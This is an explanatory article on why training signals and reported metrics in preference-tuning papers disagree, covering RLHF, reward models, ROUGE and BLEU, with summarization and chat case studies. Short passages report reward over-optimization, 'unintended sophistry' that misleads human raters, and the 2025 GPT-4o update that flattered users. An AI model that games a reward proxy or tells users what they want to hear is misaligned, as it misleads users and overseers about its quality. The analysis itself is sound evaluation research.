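# When the Reported Metric and the Training Objective Disagree in Alignment Papers

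## Training signals, reported metrics and what it means when they disagree

Preference tuning trains a large language model on judgements of which of two or more responses is better. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Developers use preference tuning to make chat assistants helpful and safe. Papers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, often propose or compare preference tuning methods.

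Alignment papers commonly report a different quantity from the one used to train the model. A team may train a model to score well with a learned model of human preferences, then report how many words its summaries share with human-written ones, or its score on a mathematics test. The training score and the reported metric sometimes move in opposite directions.

The *training signal* is the quantity that training is designed to raise or lower. The *reported metric* is the number a paper gives as evidence that its model or method is better. The *target quality* is what the authors want from the model, such as accurate and useful answers. Nobody can measure the target quality directly, so both the signal and the metric serve as proxies for it.

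Researchers usually trained summarization models to imitate human-written summaries and scored them with ROUGE, a measure of word overlap. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) called both "rough proxies for what we really care about". Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues wanted summaries that were as good as possible in their own judgement. They could not compare every pair of summaries themselves, so they hired labellers, whose comparisons were also a proxy, though a closer one. The labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

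A similar distinction exists for benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and split each into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. Only 53.4% of the reviewed articles presented evidence of construct validity, the degree to which the score supports claims about the phenomenon.

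### The preference-tuning pipeline

The classic form of preference tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard formulas for RLHF.

RLHF begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train a pretrained model further on examples of good responses. The resulting SFT model produces response $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)$.

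Next, the SFT model generates two responses to the same prompt $x$, and a labeller picks the better one. The preferred response is $y_w$ (for "winner") and the other is $y_l$ (for "loser"). Many such comparisons $(x, y_w, y_l)$ make up a dataset $\mathcal{D}$.

Developers then use the comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any single response a score. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each response has a hidden reward $r^*(x,y)$ and that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

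$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns a gap in reward into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The reward model $r_\phi$, whose adjustable parameters are $\phi$, learns by minimizing the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

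where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset. If the reward model scores the winner one point above the loser, that comparison adds 0.31 to the loss before averaging. If it scores the winner one point below, the comparison adds 1.31.

This formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt changes nothing, so a reward of 2.0 has no meaning by itself. A textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), describes a reward model as "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device". The data can also leave some differences poorly determined. In an example from *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), responses fall into two clusters. The reward model can rank responses correctly within each cluster, but the data barely determine how much higher one cluster should score than the other.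 A language model that moves from one cluster to the other in training can then receive a higher reward that few human judgements support.

In the last step, developers train the language model itself, which the literature calls the policy $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$. The policy starts as a copy of the SFT model, and training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

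The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the SFT model. The KL distance $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as the policy favours responses that the reference model would rarely produce. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Developers usually maximize this objective with proximal policy optimization (PPO).

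The penalty is used because the reward model was trained on only a narrow range of text. Stiennon and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output and keeps its responses close to those the reward model was trained on. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates the danger of moving away from the training data in a toy problem with two-dimensional actions. The reward model ranked the initial policy's actions accurately, but its accuracy fell as the policy moved, and the true reward rose at first and then got worse.

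Two variants change the training signal. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, using a classification-like loss and no separate reward model. For mathematics and code, developers can replace the reward model with a check that the answer is right or that the program passes its tests. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) surveys this approach as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

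### Objective mismatch

In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra (2023) introduced the idea of treating the gap between training and evaluation as a problem in its own right. They borrowed the term "objective mismatch" from model-based reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to predict how its environment will respond and uses those predictions to choose actions. Training improves the accuracy of the predictions, but this does not necessarily improve the actions.

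In RLHF, the reward model, the training of the policy and the evaluation can be mismatched. Lambert and Calandra examined the link between each pair. The policy's score on the reward model can climb smoothly during training yet correlate poorly with later evaluations. Reward models also typically agree with people on at most 60–75% of comparisons held out from their training. Lambert and Calandra thought the link between policy training and evaluation contributed least to the mismatch but showed it most visibly, since anyone can plot the reward beside the evaluation score. They blamed the mismatch on taking a rising reward as proof of a better model, relying on evaluations that cover only part of the model's use, and assuming that a reward model is fit to be maximized. They noted that DPO ties the reward and the policy together but leaves the choice of preference data and the evaluation as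 problematic as before.

*The Alignment Ceiling* is a position paper with no new experiments, but later work supports its doubts about the link between reward model and policy. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which tests how accurately reward models pick the better response, also compares policies trained with PPO on different reward models. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on the test produced policies of similar quality. When the reward model and the policy came from different starting models, even top-scoring reward models often failed to help. Part of the reason may be that ranking accuracy counts all errors equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that some errors are harmless to training and a few help it. Accuracy measures that weight errors by the harm they do usually tracked the final policy better, though sometimes still weakly.

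### What papers report

Reference-overlap metrics such as ROUGE and BLEU, one of the three main forms of evaluation, count the words or phrases that a response shares with a reference text. They have also served as training signals. Wang and colleagues describe work from 2016 that used BLEU as the reward for a translation model.

An AI judge is a language model that scores a response or picks the better of two. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) calls the use of such judges the dominant way of evaluating language models.

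A program can mark answers to fixed-answer benchmarks right or wrong without relying on anyone's preference. Exact matching was the most common metric in Bean and colleagues' review of papers up to 2024. In that review, 81.3% of the benchmarks used it at least in part, while 17.1% used AI judges and 13.0% used human ratings.

Verdicts from people or AI judges usually reach the reader as a win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers a model's response to that of a named opponent. In the formal definition of Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, the win rate of a model $\pi$ against an opponent $\pi_0$ is

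$$\text{WR}(\pi, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}\big[P(y \succ y_0 \mid x)\big].$$

A win rate depends on the prompts $x$, the opponent, and the judge that supplies the preference $P$. Zhang and Ranganath prove that some form of win rate is the only evaluation that respects both the preferences in the data and how often the model produces each response. The proof takes the judge's preferences as given, so it cannot show that a high win rate means good answers.

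Win rates also depend on how ties are counted. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) counts a tie as half a win, while *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) counts it as a win for neither side. With 45 wins, 20 ties and 35 losses, the first rule gives a win rate of 55% and the second 45%. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) shows the judge each pair in both orders and excludes pairs with inconsistent verdicts.

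### Two models that swap places

The numbers in this table are invented. Model A is an SFT model, and model B is the same model after RLHF, which made its answers longer and more polished.

| Measure (invented numbers) | Model A | Model B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward-model score | 1.2 | 2.0 | B |
| Word overlap with reference answers (0–100) | 31 | 26 | A |
| Win rate against a fixed opponent, AI judge | 47% | 58% | B |
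| Accuracy on a fixed-answer benchmark | 64% | 60% | A |

A paper would present RLHF as a success if it reported the reward or the win rate, and as a setback if it reported overlap or accuracy. If the 0.8 reward gap were the same on every prompt, the reward model would predict that labellers choose B over A 69% of the time, but this would not show whether B's answers are correct.

Some disagreements are only noise. The team developing the open model Olmo 3 ran its evaluations three times on each of 14 models. The resulting standard deviations, which Lambert gives in *Lecture 12* of a course on RLHF, were 1.48 points on GPQA (hard science questions), 1.24 on the AI-judged AlpacaEval and 0.22 on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on general knowledge). A one-point drop on GPQA might therefore disappear in a rerun, though a four-point drop in accuracy would probably remain. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks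 that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Four readings of a disagreement

If the gap between A and B is real, it has four possible explanations, and several can hold at once.

*The metric is a poor measure.* Perhaps B's answers are better but use different words from the reference, or perhaps A's are better and the judge overrated B's because they were polished. Deciding between these requires independent evidence about the metric. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, gathered such evidence by editing responses. A valid judge should change its verdict when an edit alters the relevant quality and keep it otherwise. Judges that met a high bar for stability averaged 0.945 on stability but only 0.319 on responsiveness to real changes. Simple agreement rates can hide such weaknesses. Norman and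 colleagues tested 21 judges and found that correcting for chance agreement lowered their scores on the chat benchmark MT-Bench by 33 to 41 points.

*Training over-optimized the signal.* The reward may keep rising after the target quality has begun to fall. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimized model does earn more reward on new prompts, but the reward no longer tracks what users want. If this explains model B, an earlier checkpoint from the same training run should give better answers than the final one. Human approval can also diverge from the truth. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) cites a study of "unintended sophistry" in which performance after RLHF rose by 9.4 as judged by human evaluators, while an oracle reward, used as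 a measure of actual performance, changed by −1.8. Even if the small drop is treated as no change, the evaluators saw an improvement that the oracle reward did not show.

*Training did not achieve its own objective.* The signal and the metric may both be sound while the optimizer fails to maximize the signal. Zhang and Ranganath isolated this problem using Pythia-2.8b, a small open model. One judge model labelled the training comparisons and scored the final win rates, so training and evaluation used the same standard. RLHF still fell well short of the win rate that theory predicted. The results got worse when the researchers removed the reward model's errors by training directly on the judge's preferences. On one dataset, at $\beta = 0.001$, the win rate over the starting model was 70.5% with the learned reward and 42.0% with the judge's preferences, so the second model was worse than its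 starting point by the standard it was trained to maximize. The reduction in training loss predicted the win rate better than the choice of objective did.

*The two measure different desirable qualities.* B may explain more clearly while A makes fewer mistakes, in which case every number in the table is right. Bean and colleagues describe a principle from psychological testing that a valid measure should correlate with tests of similar phenomena and only with those. By that principle, a weak correlation between a chat score and a mathematics score is not a fault in either. Developers have to decide which quality they want more of. In *Lecture 9* of the same course, Lambert reports that the Olmo 3 team chose to release a checkpoint with higher scores in mathematics, code and reasoning instead of others that did best on AI-judged chat tests.

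### When agreement proves little

When the reward and the reported metric share a source, such as the same judge or the same labellers' tastes, a rise in both is only weak evidence that the model has improved. Lambert and Calandra warned that the parts of an RLHF system can become "contaminated with each other and correlated" unless researchers hold some of them fixed. A related problem, metric interference, occurs when the metric used to score a system, or a closely related metric, has also helped to shape that system.

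Surface features are one likely source of error shared by reward models and AI judges. Chen and colleagues' predictors, which used only the surface form of two responses, matched 55–67% of the labels in five public datasets, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. A reward model and an AI judge that both rely on such features could agree often even if neither tracks accuracy.

Agreement between a training signal and a metric can be misleading, as it was in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that validated almost anything users told it. According to Lambert, the training included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this reward overpowered the main ones. Offline benchmarks looked good, and in A/B tests, which show different versions to different users, people preferred the new model. But thumbs-up ratings and A/B tests both measure whether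 users like a response as they read it, so the A/B results gave little independent evidence that the training had improved the model. Expert testers had said that the model "felt off", but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI withdrew the update three days after release.

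## Summaries trained on human preferences and scored by ROUGE

Researchers tried preference tuning on summarization early, when ROUGE was the standard metric for summaries. In three studies published between 2019 and 2022, people preferred the summaries that scored lower on ROUGE.

### How ROUGE scores a summary

ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) has several variants. ROUGE-1 counts the single words a summary shares with its reference, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them.

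For ROUGE-1, let $c_S(w)$ and $c_R(w)$ be the number of times the word $w$ occurs in the summary $S$ and the reference $R$. The number of matching words is

$$M = \sum_w \min\big(c_S(w),\, c_R(w)\big).$$

Precision $p$ is the share of the summary's words that match, and recall $r$ is the share of the reference's words that match. The F1 score combines them:

$$p = \frac{M}{|S|}, \qquad r = \frac{M}{|R|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2pr}{p+r}.$$

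Suppose the reference is "the judge dismissed the lawsuit". The summary "the judge delayed the lawsuit" is false, but four of its five words match. Precision and recall are both 4/5, so its ROUGE-1 F1 is 0.80. The summary "a court threw out the case" is true, but its only matching word is "the". Precision is 1/6 and recall is 1/5, so its F1 is 0.18. The false summary also scores higher on ROUGE-2 (0.50 to 0) and ROUGE-L (0.80 to 0.18). Papers usually multiply these scores by 100.

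*A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) warns that shared terms can produce a high score whatever the summary means, and that a correct paraphrase loses points for using synonyms.

Averaging over many articles can hide such errors. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier findings that ROUGE ranks whole systems reliably but can hardly separate good from mediocre summaries of the same article. Even the averages can mislead if one system paraphrases more than another, because the correct summaries of the system that paraphrases more lose points across many articles. Preference tuning can create such a difference, since it does not train the model to reproduce a reference's wording.

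### A learned reward in place of ROUGE

Some developers had used ROUGE itself as the reward in reinforcement learning. Böhm and colleagues compared ROUGE with human ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 articles from CNN/DailyMail (CNN/DM), a dataset that pairs news articles with the bullet-point highlights published beside them. The correlation between ROUGE-1 and the ratings was 0.29, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Only 39% of the summaries that counted as good by ROUGE-1 had human ratings that met the researchers' definition of good.

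They then trained a reward model on the ratings. Its inputs were the article and the summary, with no reference summary, and its scores had a correlation of 0.505 with held-out ratings.

Finally, they trained the same summarization system with each reward. Replacing ROUGE with the learned reward lowered ROUGE-L from 38.5 to 37.5 but raised the average human rating from 1.75 to 2.20 on a three-point scale. The learned reward produced the higher-rated summary for 75% of the articles, and ROUGE did so for 15%. Only three people rated the summaries, which covered only 20 articles. But redundancy is easy to verify, and six summaries from the ROUGE-trained system contained redundant sentences, compared with two from the other.

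### Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit summaries

Stiennon and colleagues applied the full RLHF pipeline to much larger models. They used Reddit posts whose writers had added a "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), a short summary of the post. They avoided training on CNN/DM because copying sentences from the article works very well there. The filtered dataset contained 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, a narrow range that limited the effect of length.

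Before reading a post and comparing two summaries of it, labellers wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. The team released 64,832 comparisons and trained reward models and policies with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters.

Labellers preferred the 1.3B feedback model's summaries to the Reddit authors' own 61% of the time. They preferred those of an SFT model ten times larger 43% of the time. In separate ratings, the feedback models scored higher than the SFT models on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Labellers gave the top overall score to 45% of the 6.7B feedback model's summaries, 20% of the 6.7B SFT model's and 23% of the Reddit authors'.

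The feedback models also wrote longer summaries, which labellers could have preferred because they covered more of the post. To estimate this effect, the team fitted a logistic regression that predicted the labellers' choices from which two models were compared and the ratio of the summaries' lengths. Setting the lengths equal lowered the feedback models' preference rate against the references by about 5 percentage points, but labellers still preferred the 6.7B model's summaries about 65% of the time. Length accounted for about a third of that model's advantage over the SFT model of the same size.

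ROUGE scores did not reflect the improvement. The feedback models scored slightly lower than the SFT models at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable next token, but higher at higher temperatures, where sampling is more random. A paper that reported only ROUGE at temperature 0, the setting Stiennon and colleagues used for their human evaluations, would have made RLHF look slightly worse than SFT.

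ROUGE scores and labellers' preferences did agree when the team tested its Reddit-trained models on CNN/DM news articles. The feedback models had higher ROUGE scores than the SFT models, and the labellers also preferred them.

Stiennon and colleagues also tested optimizing for ROUGE. They drew up to 2,048 summaries of each post from the 1.3B SFT model, kept the one with the highest score, and had labellers compare it with the reference. Selecting by ROUGE stopped improving the summaries sooner than selecting by a reward model did, and at a much lower preference rate, although selecting too aggressively by a reward model also eventually reduced quality.

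ROUGE and human preferences disagree partly because ROUGE measures overlap with a reference summary. A copy of the reference gets a perfect score, and a better summary loses points wherever its wording differs. Optimizing for ROUGE therefore cannot train a model to write better summaries than its references, and labellers already preferred summaries from models trained on human feedback to those references.

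### GPT-3 and news summaries

Many researchers still trusted ROUGE differences of perhaps five points or more. Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, found a difference of about seven points in favor of the summaries that people liked less.

"News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3" compared three systems. The first was text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. The researchers asked it to summarize each article in a set number of sentences. They did not know exactly how OpenAI had trained it, so their study is better evidence about ROUGE than about preference tuning. The second system, BRIO, was trained on the reference summaries in the standard news datasets and held the best published results on those datasets. The third, T0, had learned many tasks from instructions, including summarization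 on some of the same datasets.

The researchers collected 100 recent articles from CNN and 100 from the BBC. Three annotators per article chose the best and worst summaries, and could choose more than one. They were given no definition of quality and were told to imagine what they would like to see while browsing the web. The researchers computed ROUGE separately, on 500 older articles from each standard test set (XSum for the BBC).

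| System | Voted best, CNN | Voted worst, CNN | ROUGE-L, CNN | Voted best, BBC | Voted worst, BBC | ROUGE-L, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 58% | 9% | 24.7 | 57% | 15% | 20.6 |
| BRIO | 36% | 24% | 31.4 | 20% | 56% | 41.0 |
| T0 | 8% | 67% | 28.5 | 30% | 29% | 35.8 |

On the BBC articles, the order by ROUGE-L was the exact reverse of the order by annotators' votes. The way XSum was built helps explain this. Its creators removed the first sentence of each article and used it as the reference summary, so a model trained on XSum learns to write a sentence that may contain facts missing from the text it receives. Annotators who voted BRIO's BBC summaries worst often said they contained misleading or incorrect information. Before the vote, the researchers replaced about 30% of BRIO's original outputs on these articles because they were very poor, so its results might otherwise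 have been even worse.

The votes and the ROUGE scores came from different articles, so differences between the articles could explain the conflict. Jain, Keshava and colleagues (2023) largely ruled this out in *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Text Summarization with In-Context Learning* by having three new annotators rate the same systems from 1 to 5 on 100 of the older CNN articles. GPT-3 again came first, with 4.80 against 4.65 for BRIO and 4.27 for T0. It again came last on ROUGE-L, with 22.1 against 28.2 for BRIO and 26.6 for T0. An AI judge ranked the systems as the annotators did, but it was a version of GPT-3, so its preference for GPT-3's summaries adds little evidence.

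Goyal and colleagues also tried metrics that compare the summary with the article and need no reference at test time. None of them matched the human ranking on both CNN/DM and XSum. FactCC and DAE, which estimate whether an article supports a summary, still depended on references indirectly because they had been trained on reference summaries as examples of correct output. QuestEval and QAFactEval, which check summaries by generating and answering questions, did not have this problem. But researchers had tested them only on systems trained to imitate references, and had chosen their components to catch those systems' errors.

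These metrics also tended to give lower scores to summaries that used more of their own wording. On CNN, GPT-3 scored 0.67 on DAE and BRIO scored 0.76, although the researchers rarely found factual errors in GPT-3's summaries. On XSum, where GPT-3 stayed closer to the article's wording than BRIO did, GPT-3 scored 0.64 and BRIO scored 0.30.

### Was ROUGE at fault, or the raters?

Disagreement between ROUGE and human preferences does not by itself show which is wrong. Raters can reward length or fluency and miss factual errors. But some of the evidence against ROUGE does not depend on human judgements of quality.

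Casola, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *References Matter*, studied 100 CNN/DM articles that each had ten crowd-written summaries as well as the original reference. Human summaries scored against the others for the same article averaged only 28.5 out of 100 on ROUGE-L. ROUGE-1 scores for the human summaries of one article typically spanned about 35 points, while the scores of the tested models spanned less than 20. A model's ROUGE score can therefore depend heavily on who wrote the reference.

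The ranking of models also depended on which reference was used. Casola and colleagues repeatedly drew one reference per article at random, ranked 20 models by the result, and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Tau averaged 0.51 for ROUGE-1, 0.62 for ROUGE-L and 0.86 for BLEURT, a metric that uses a language model trained on human ratings. ROUGE became more stable with more references, but most datasets have only one per article.

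The standard CNN/DM references are also weak summaries. Stiennon and colleagues found that their labellers preferred the first three sentences of an article to its reference, by 6.23 to 5.54 on a seven-point scale. The three-sentence extracts were about 50% longer, but they still scored slightly higher after adjusting for length, at 5.68. Surprised, the researchers read the 20 cases, out of 143, in which labellers had favoured the extract by three points or more. In 13 of them the reference left out a key point, often because its writer assumed that readers had seen the headline. In 10 it contained information not in the article. The researchers concluded that the labellers' choices were reasonable.

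Casola and colleagues reached a similar conclusion without raters. They scored the original CNN/DM references against the ten crowd-written summaries, as if a model had written the references. On ROUGE and similar metrics, the original references scored below nearly all the models. So the errors in Goyal and colleagues' ROUGE results may come partly from the references and partly from the formula.

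The raters also need testing. Stiennon and colleagues measured how often different predictors matched a labeller's choice between two summaries from the same model. Random guessing would match 50% of the time.

| Predictor of a labeller's choice | 1.3B SFT model's summaries | 6.7B SFT model's summaries | 6.7B feedback model's summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher ROUGE | 57.7% | 56.9% | 49.9% |
| Longer summary | 54.4% | 56.9% | 55.8% |
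| Another labeller | 68.6% | 70.8% | 60.4% |
| 6.7B reward model | 70.8% | 69.7% | 62.3% |

The feedback model's summaries were harder to tell apart, and labellers agreed with one another less often. But only ROUGE fell to about 50% accuracy, which is what every predictor would have scored if the labellers had chosen at random. Even choosing the longer summary worked better. The reward model's 62.3% is weaker evidence, because it had learned from the same labellers. The researchers' own judgements are a better check, and they agreed with the labellers 73% of the time on the comparisons behind the main results.

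Stiennon and colleagues also tested whether labellers noticed small improvements. They had some labellers improve summaries with minor edits and others compare the two versions without knowing which was which. The second group chose the improved version 88.6% of the time when the edit made the summary longer and 76.2% when it made it shorter. The labellers may have had some bias towards length, but they usually recognized a better summary even when it was shorter. ROUGE-1, by contrast, does not change if someone shuffles the words of a summary.

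The GPT-3 study gives more reason to doubt the raters. All three annotators chose GPT-3's summary as best for fewer than 30% of the articles. For more than 60%, at least one annotator chose the summary from the runner-up, which was BRIO on CNN and T0 on the BBC. GPT-3 also wrote the longest summaries. On CNN they averaged roughly 68 words, compared with 58 for BRIO and 40 for T0, and annotators who voted T0 worst often cited shortness as a reason. Length may have inflated GPT-3's lead, but that does not make ROUGE a better measure of quality. Annotators liked T0's short summaries least on CNN, yet those summaries scored higher than GPT-3's on ROUGE-L.

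### How researchers score summaries now

ROUGE has remained common. Casola and colleagues surveyed summarization papers from three language-technology conferences in 2023 and 2024 and found that 79% used it. BERTScore, the next most common reference-based metric, appeared in 44%. It uses a language model to compare words by their meaning in context, so synonyms can count as matches.

They also collected new ratings of summaries that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and two smaller models wrote for 48 documents in 12 genres. Raters generally scored these summaries above human-written ones. The ratings correlated weakly or not at all with the reference-based metrics, and adding references did not help. This may be partly because all four models averaged above 4 out of 5 on every criterion, which left few differences for any metric to detect.

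AI judges are the main alternative, and they usually work without reference summaries. *LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared small open-weight judges with older metrics on seven datasets of human-rated summaries. On short news articles, a majority vote of three judges reached a Kendall's tau of 0.84 with human ratings of accuracy, versus 0.65 for the best older metric.

The advantage disappeared when models trained with reinforcement learning wrote the summaries of Reddit TL;DR posts. The best judge reached 0.35 for accuracy and 0.36 for coverage, the best older metrics reached 0.38 and 0.35, and ROUGE-1 reached 0.19 and 0.29. These ROUGE figures are not directly comparable with those of Stiennon and colleagues, because Nguyen and colleagues focused on evaluation without reference summaries and may have measured overlap with the post itself.

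The judges did worst on long documents. For government reports averaging more than 27,000 words, three judges combined had a correlation of at most 0.02 with human ratings of coverage, compared with 0.58 for the best older metric. The judges had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, so stronger models may do better.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that word overlap may still be useful for patents, where replacing a technical term can change the legal meaning. ROUGE-1 had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy on their patent dataset, but with only six systems to compare, the result was not statistically significant.

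Summaries of computer code show a similar pattern. *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (2026), a literature review, finds that BLEU and ROUGE often correlate weakly with human preferences, even where AI judges do well. It also notes that some studies use AI judges without measuring how often the judges agree with people.

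## Chat assistants trained on preferences and scored by BLEU

Some papers on preference tuning score chat responses with BLEU (Bilingual Evaluation Understudy), an overlap metric designed for machine translation. Overlap is less suited to chat than to summarization, because two good summaries of an article at least describe the same events, while two good answers to an open-ended request may have no content in common.

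### How BLEU scores a response

BLEU counts the n-grams (runs of $n$ consecutive words) that a response shares with one or more references, usually for $n$ from 1 to 4. Let $c_h(g)$ be the number of times the n-gram $g$ occurs in the response $h$, and $c_r(g)$ the number of times it occurs in a reference $r$ from the set $\mathcal{R}$. The precision for each $n$ is

$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{g} \min\big(c_h(g),\ \max_{r\in\mathcal{R}} c_r(g)\big)}{\sum_{g} c_h(g)}.$$

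The minimum stops a response from earning extra matches by repeating a phrase. BLEU takes the geometric mean of the four precisions and multiplies it by a brevity penalty, BP:

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP}\cdot\exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\log p_n\Big), \qquad \text{BP} = \min\big(1,\ e^{\,1-|r|/|h|}\big).$$

Here $r$ is the length of the reference closest in length to the response. Without BLEU's brevity penalty, a response of a few safe words could score very well. With it, a response half as long as the reference keeps 37% of its score.

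Suppose a user asks how to fall asleep faster, and the reference is "try to go to bed at the same time every night". The response "try to go to bed at a different time every night" is bad advice, but its 1-gram to 4-gram precisions are 9/11, 7/10, 5/9 and 3/8, for a BLEU score of 58.8 out of 100. "Avoid caffeine after lunch and keep your bedroom dark" is good advice and scores 0. Recognizing synonyms would not help much, because the second response gives different advice from the reference.

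Extra references help by covering more of the possible good answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that BLEU was meant for translations with several references, and that good responses to open-ended requests often score near zero against a single reference. The longer n-grams are much of the reason for these low scores, since independently written texts rarely share exact four-word sequences, as *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) points out.

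### Preference Ranking Optimization

Song, Yu and colleagues (2023) introduced a training method called PRO in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* and reported both BLEU and a reward score. They trained LLaMA-7B, an open model, on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which people marked the better of two assistant responses. The dataset has one part on harmlessness and three on helpfulness. To compute BLEU, they compared the model's response with the preferred response in each of the 8,552 test conversations.

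PRO can learn from rankings of any length. With two responses, and leaving out a scaling factor taken from a reward model, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PRO}} = -\log\sigma\big(s(x,y_w)-s(x,y_l)\big) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}},$$

where $s(x,y)$ is the average log-probability that the model gives to each token of a response. The first term makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. The second trains the model to imitate the preferred response, with a weight $\lambda$ of 0.05.

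Song and colleagues used BLEU to measure "text quality" and a reward model to measure human preference. They evaluated with a different reward model from the one used in training, so a method could not score well just by exploiting the training model's particular errors. Their results on the original dataset are below, along with those of two models they did not tune, included for comparison.

| Model | BLEU | Evaluation reward |
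|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, untuned | 13.13 | 38.94 |
| SFT | 21.80 | 48.83 |
| RLHF | 21.19 | 48.93 |
| Chain of Hindsight (CoH) | **24.06** | 45.00 |
| DPO | 22.62 | 52.75 |
| RRHF | 20.91 | 52.25 |
| PRO | 21.54 | **55.35** |
| ChatGPT | 22.56 | 68.48 |

CoH trains a model on good and bad responses labelled with opposite keywords. Among the six tuned versions of LLaMA-7B, it has the highest BLEU and the lowest reward. PRO has the highest reward but comes fourth on BLEU, behind plain SFT. Kendall's tau between the BLEU and reward rankings is −0.33. Song and colleagues based their case for PRO on reward, but CoH would be the best method in the same table if judged by BLEU.

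ChatGPT's scores suggest that BLEU is less reliable than the reward score. ChatGPT is 1.5 points below CoH on BLEU but 23 points above it on reward, and few people would expect CoH, a tuned LLaMA-7B, to be the better assistant. BLEU did separate the untuned LLaMA-7B from all the tuned versions, so it could detect a large difference in quality, but it could not rank the competent models.

The order of the methods by reward was not entirely stable either. When Song and colleagues added a response from Alpaca, another tuned LLaMA, to each training ranking, DPO had a higher reward than PRO (59.27 versus 58.72).

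Removing the imitation term from PRO's loss lowered BLEU from 21.54 to 9.85, but reward only from 55.35 to 53.25. On the harmlessness conversations, BLEU fell from 12.05 to 6.94 while reward rose from 62.96 to 67.20. One explanation is that the term trains the model to imitate the dataset's preferred responses, which are also the BLEU references, so dropping it lowers BLEU even if the responses are just as good. Another is that the text got worse and the reward scores didn't reflect it, which the term was meant to prevent.

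A more extreme test favours the second explanation. With both the imitation term and the scaling factor removed, BLEU on the harmlessness conversations fell to 0.88, compared with 10.82 for the untuned model, yet the reward was 52.81, still higher than CoH's 45.47. A BLEU score that close to zero suggests broken text, so a collapse in BLEU may be a useful warning even when small differences mean little.

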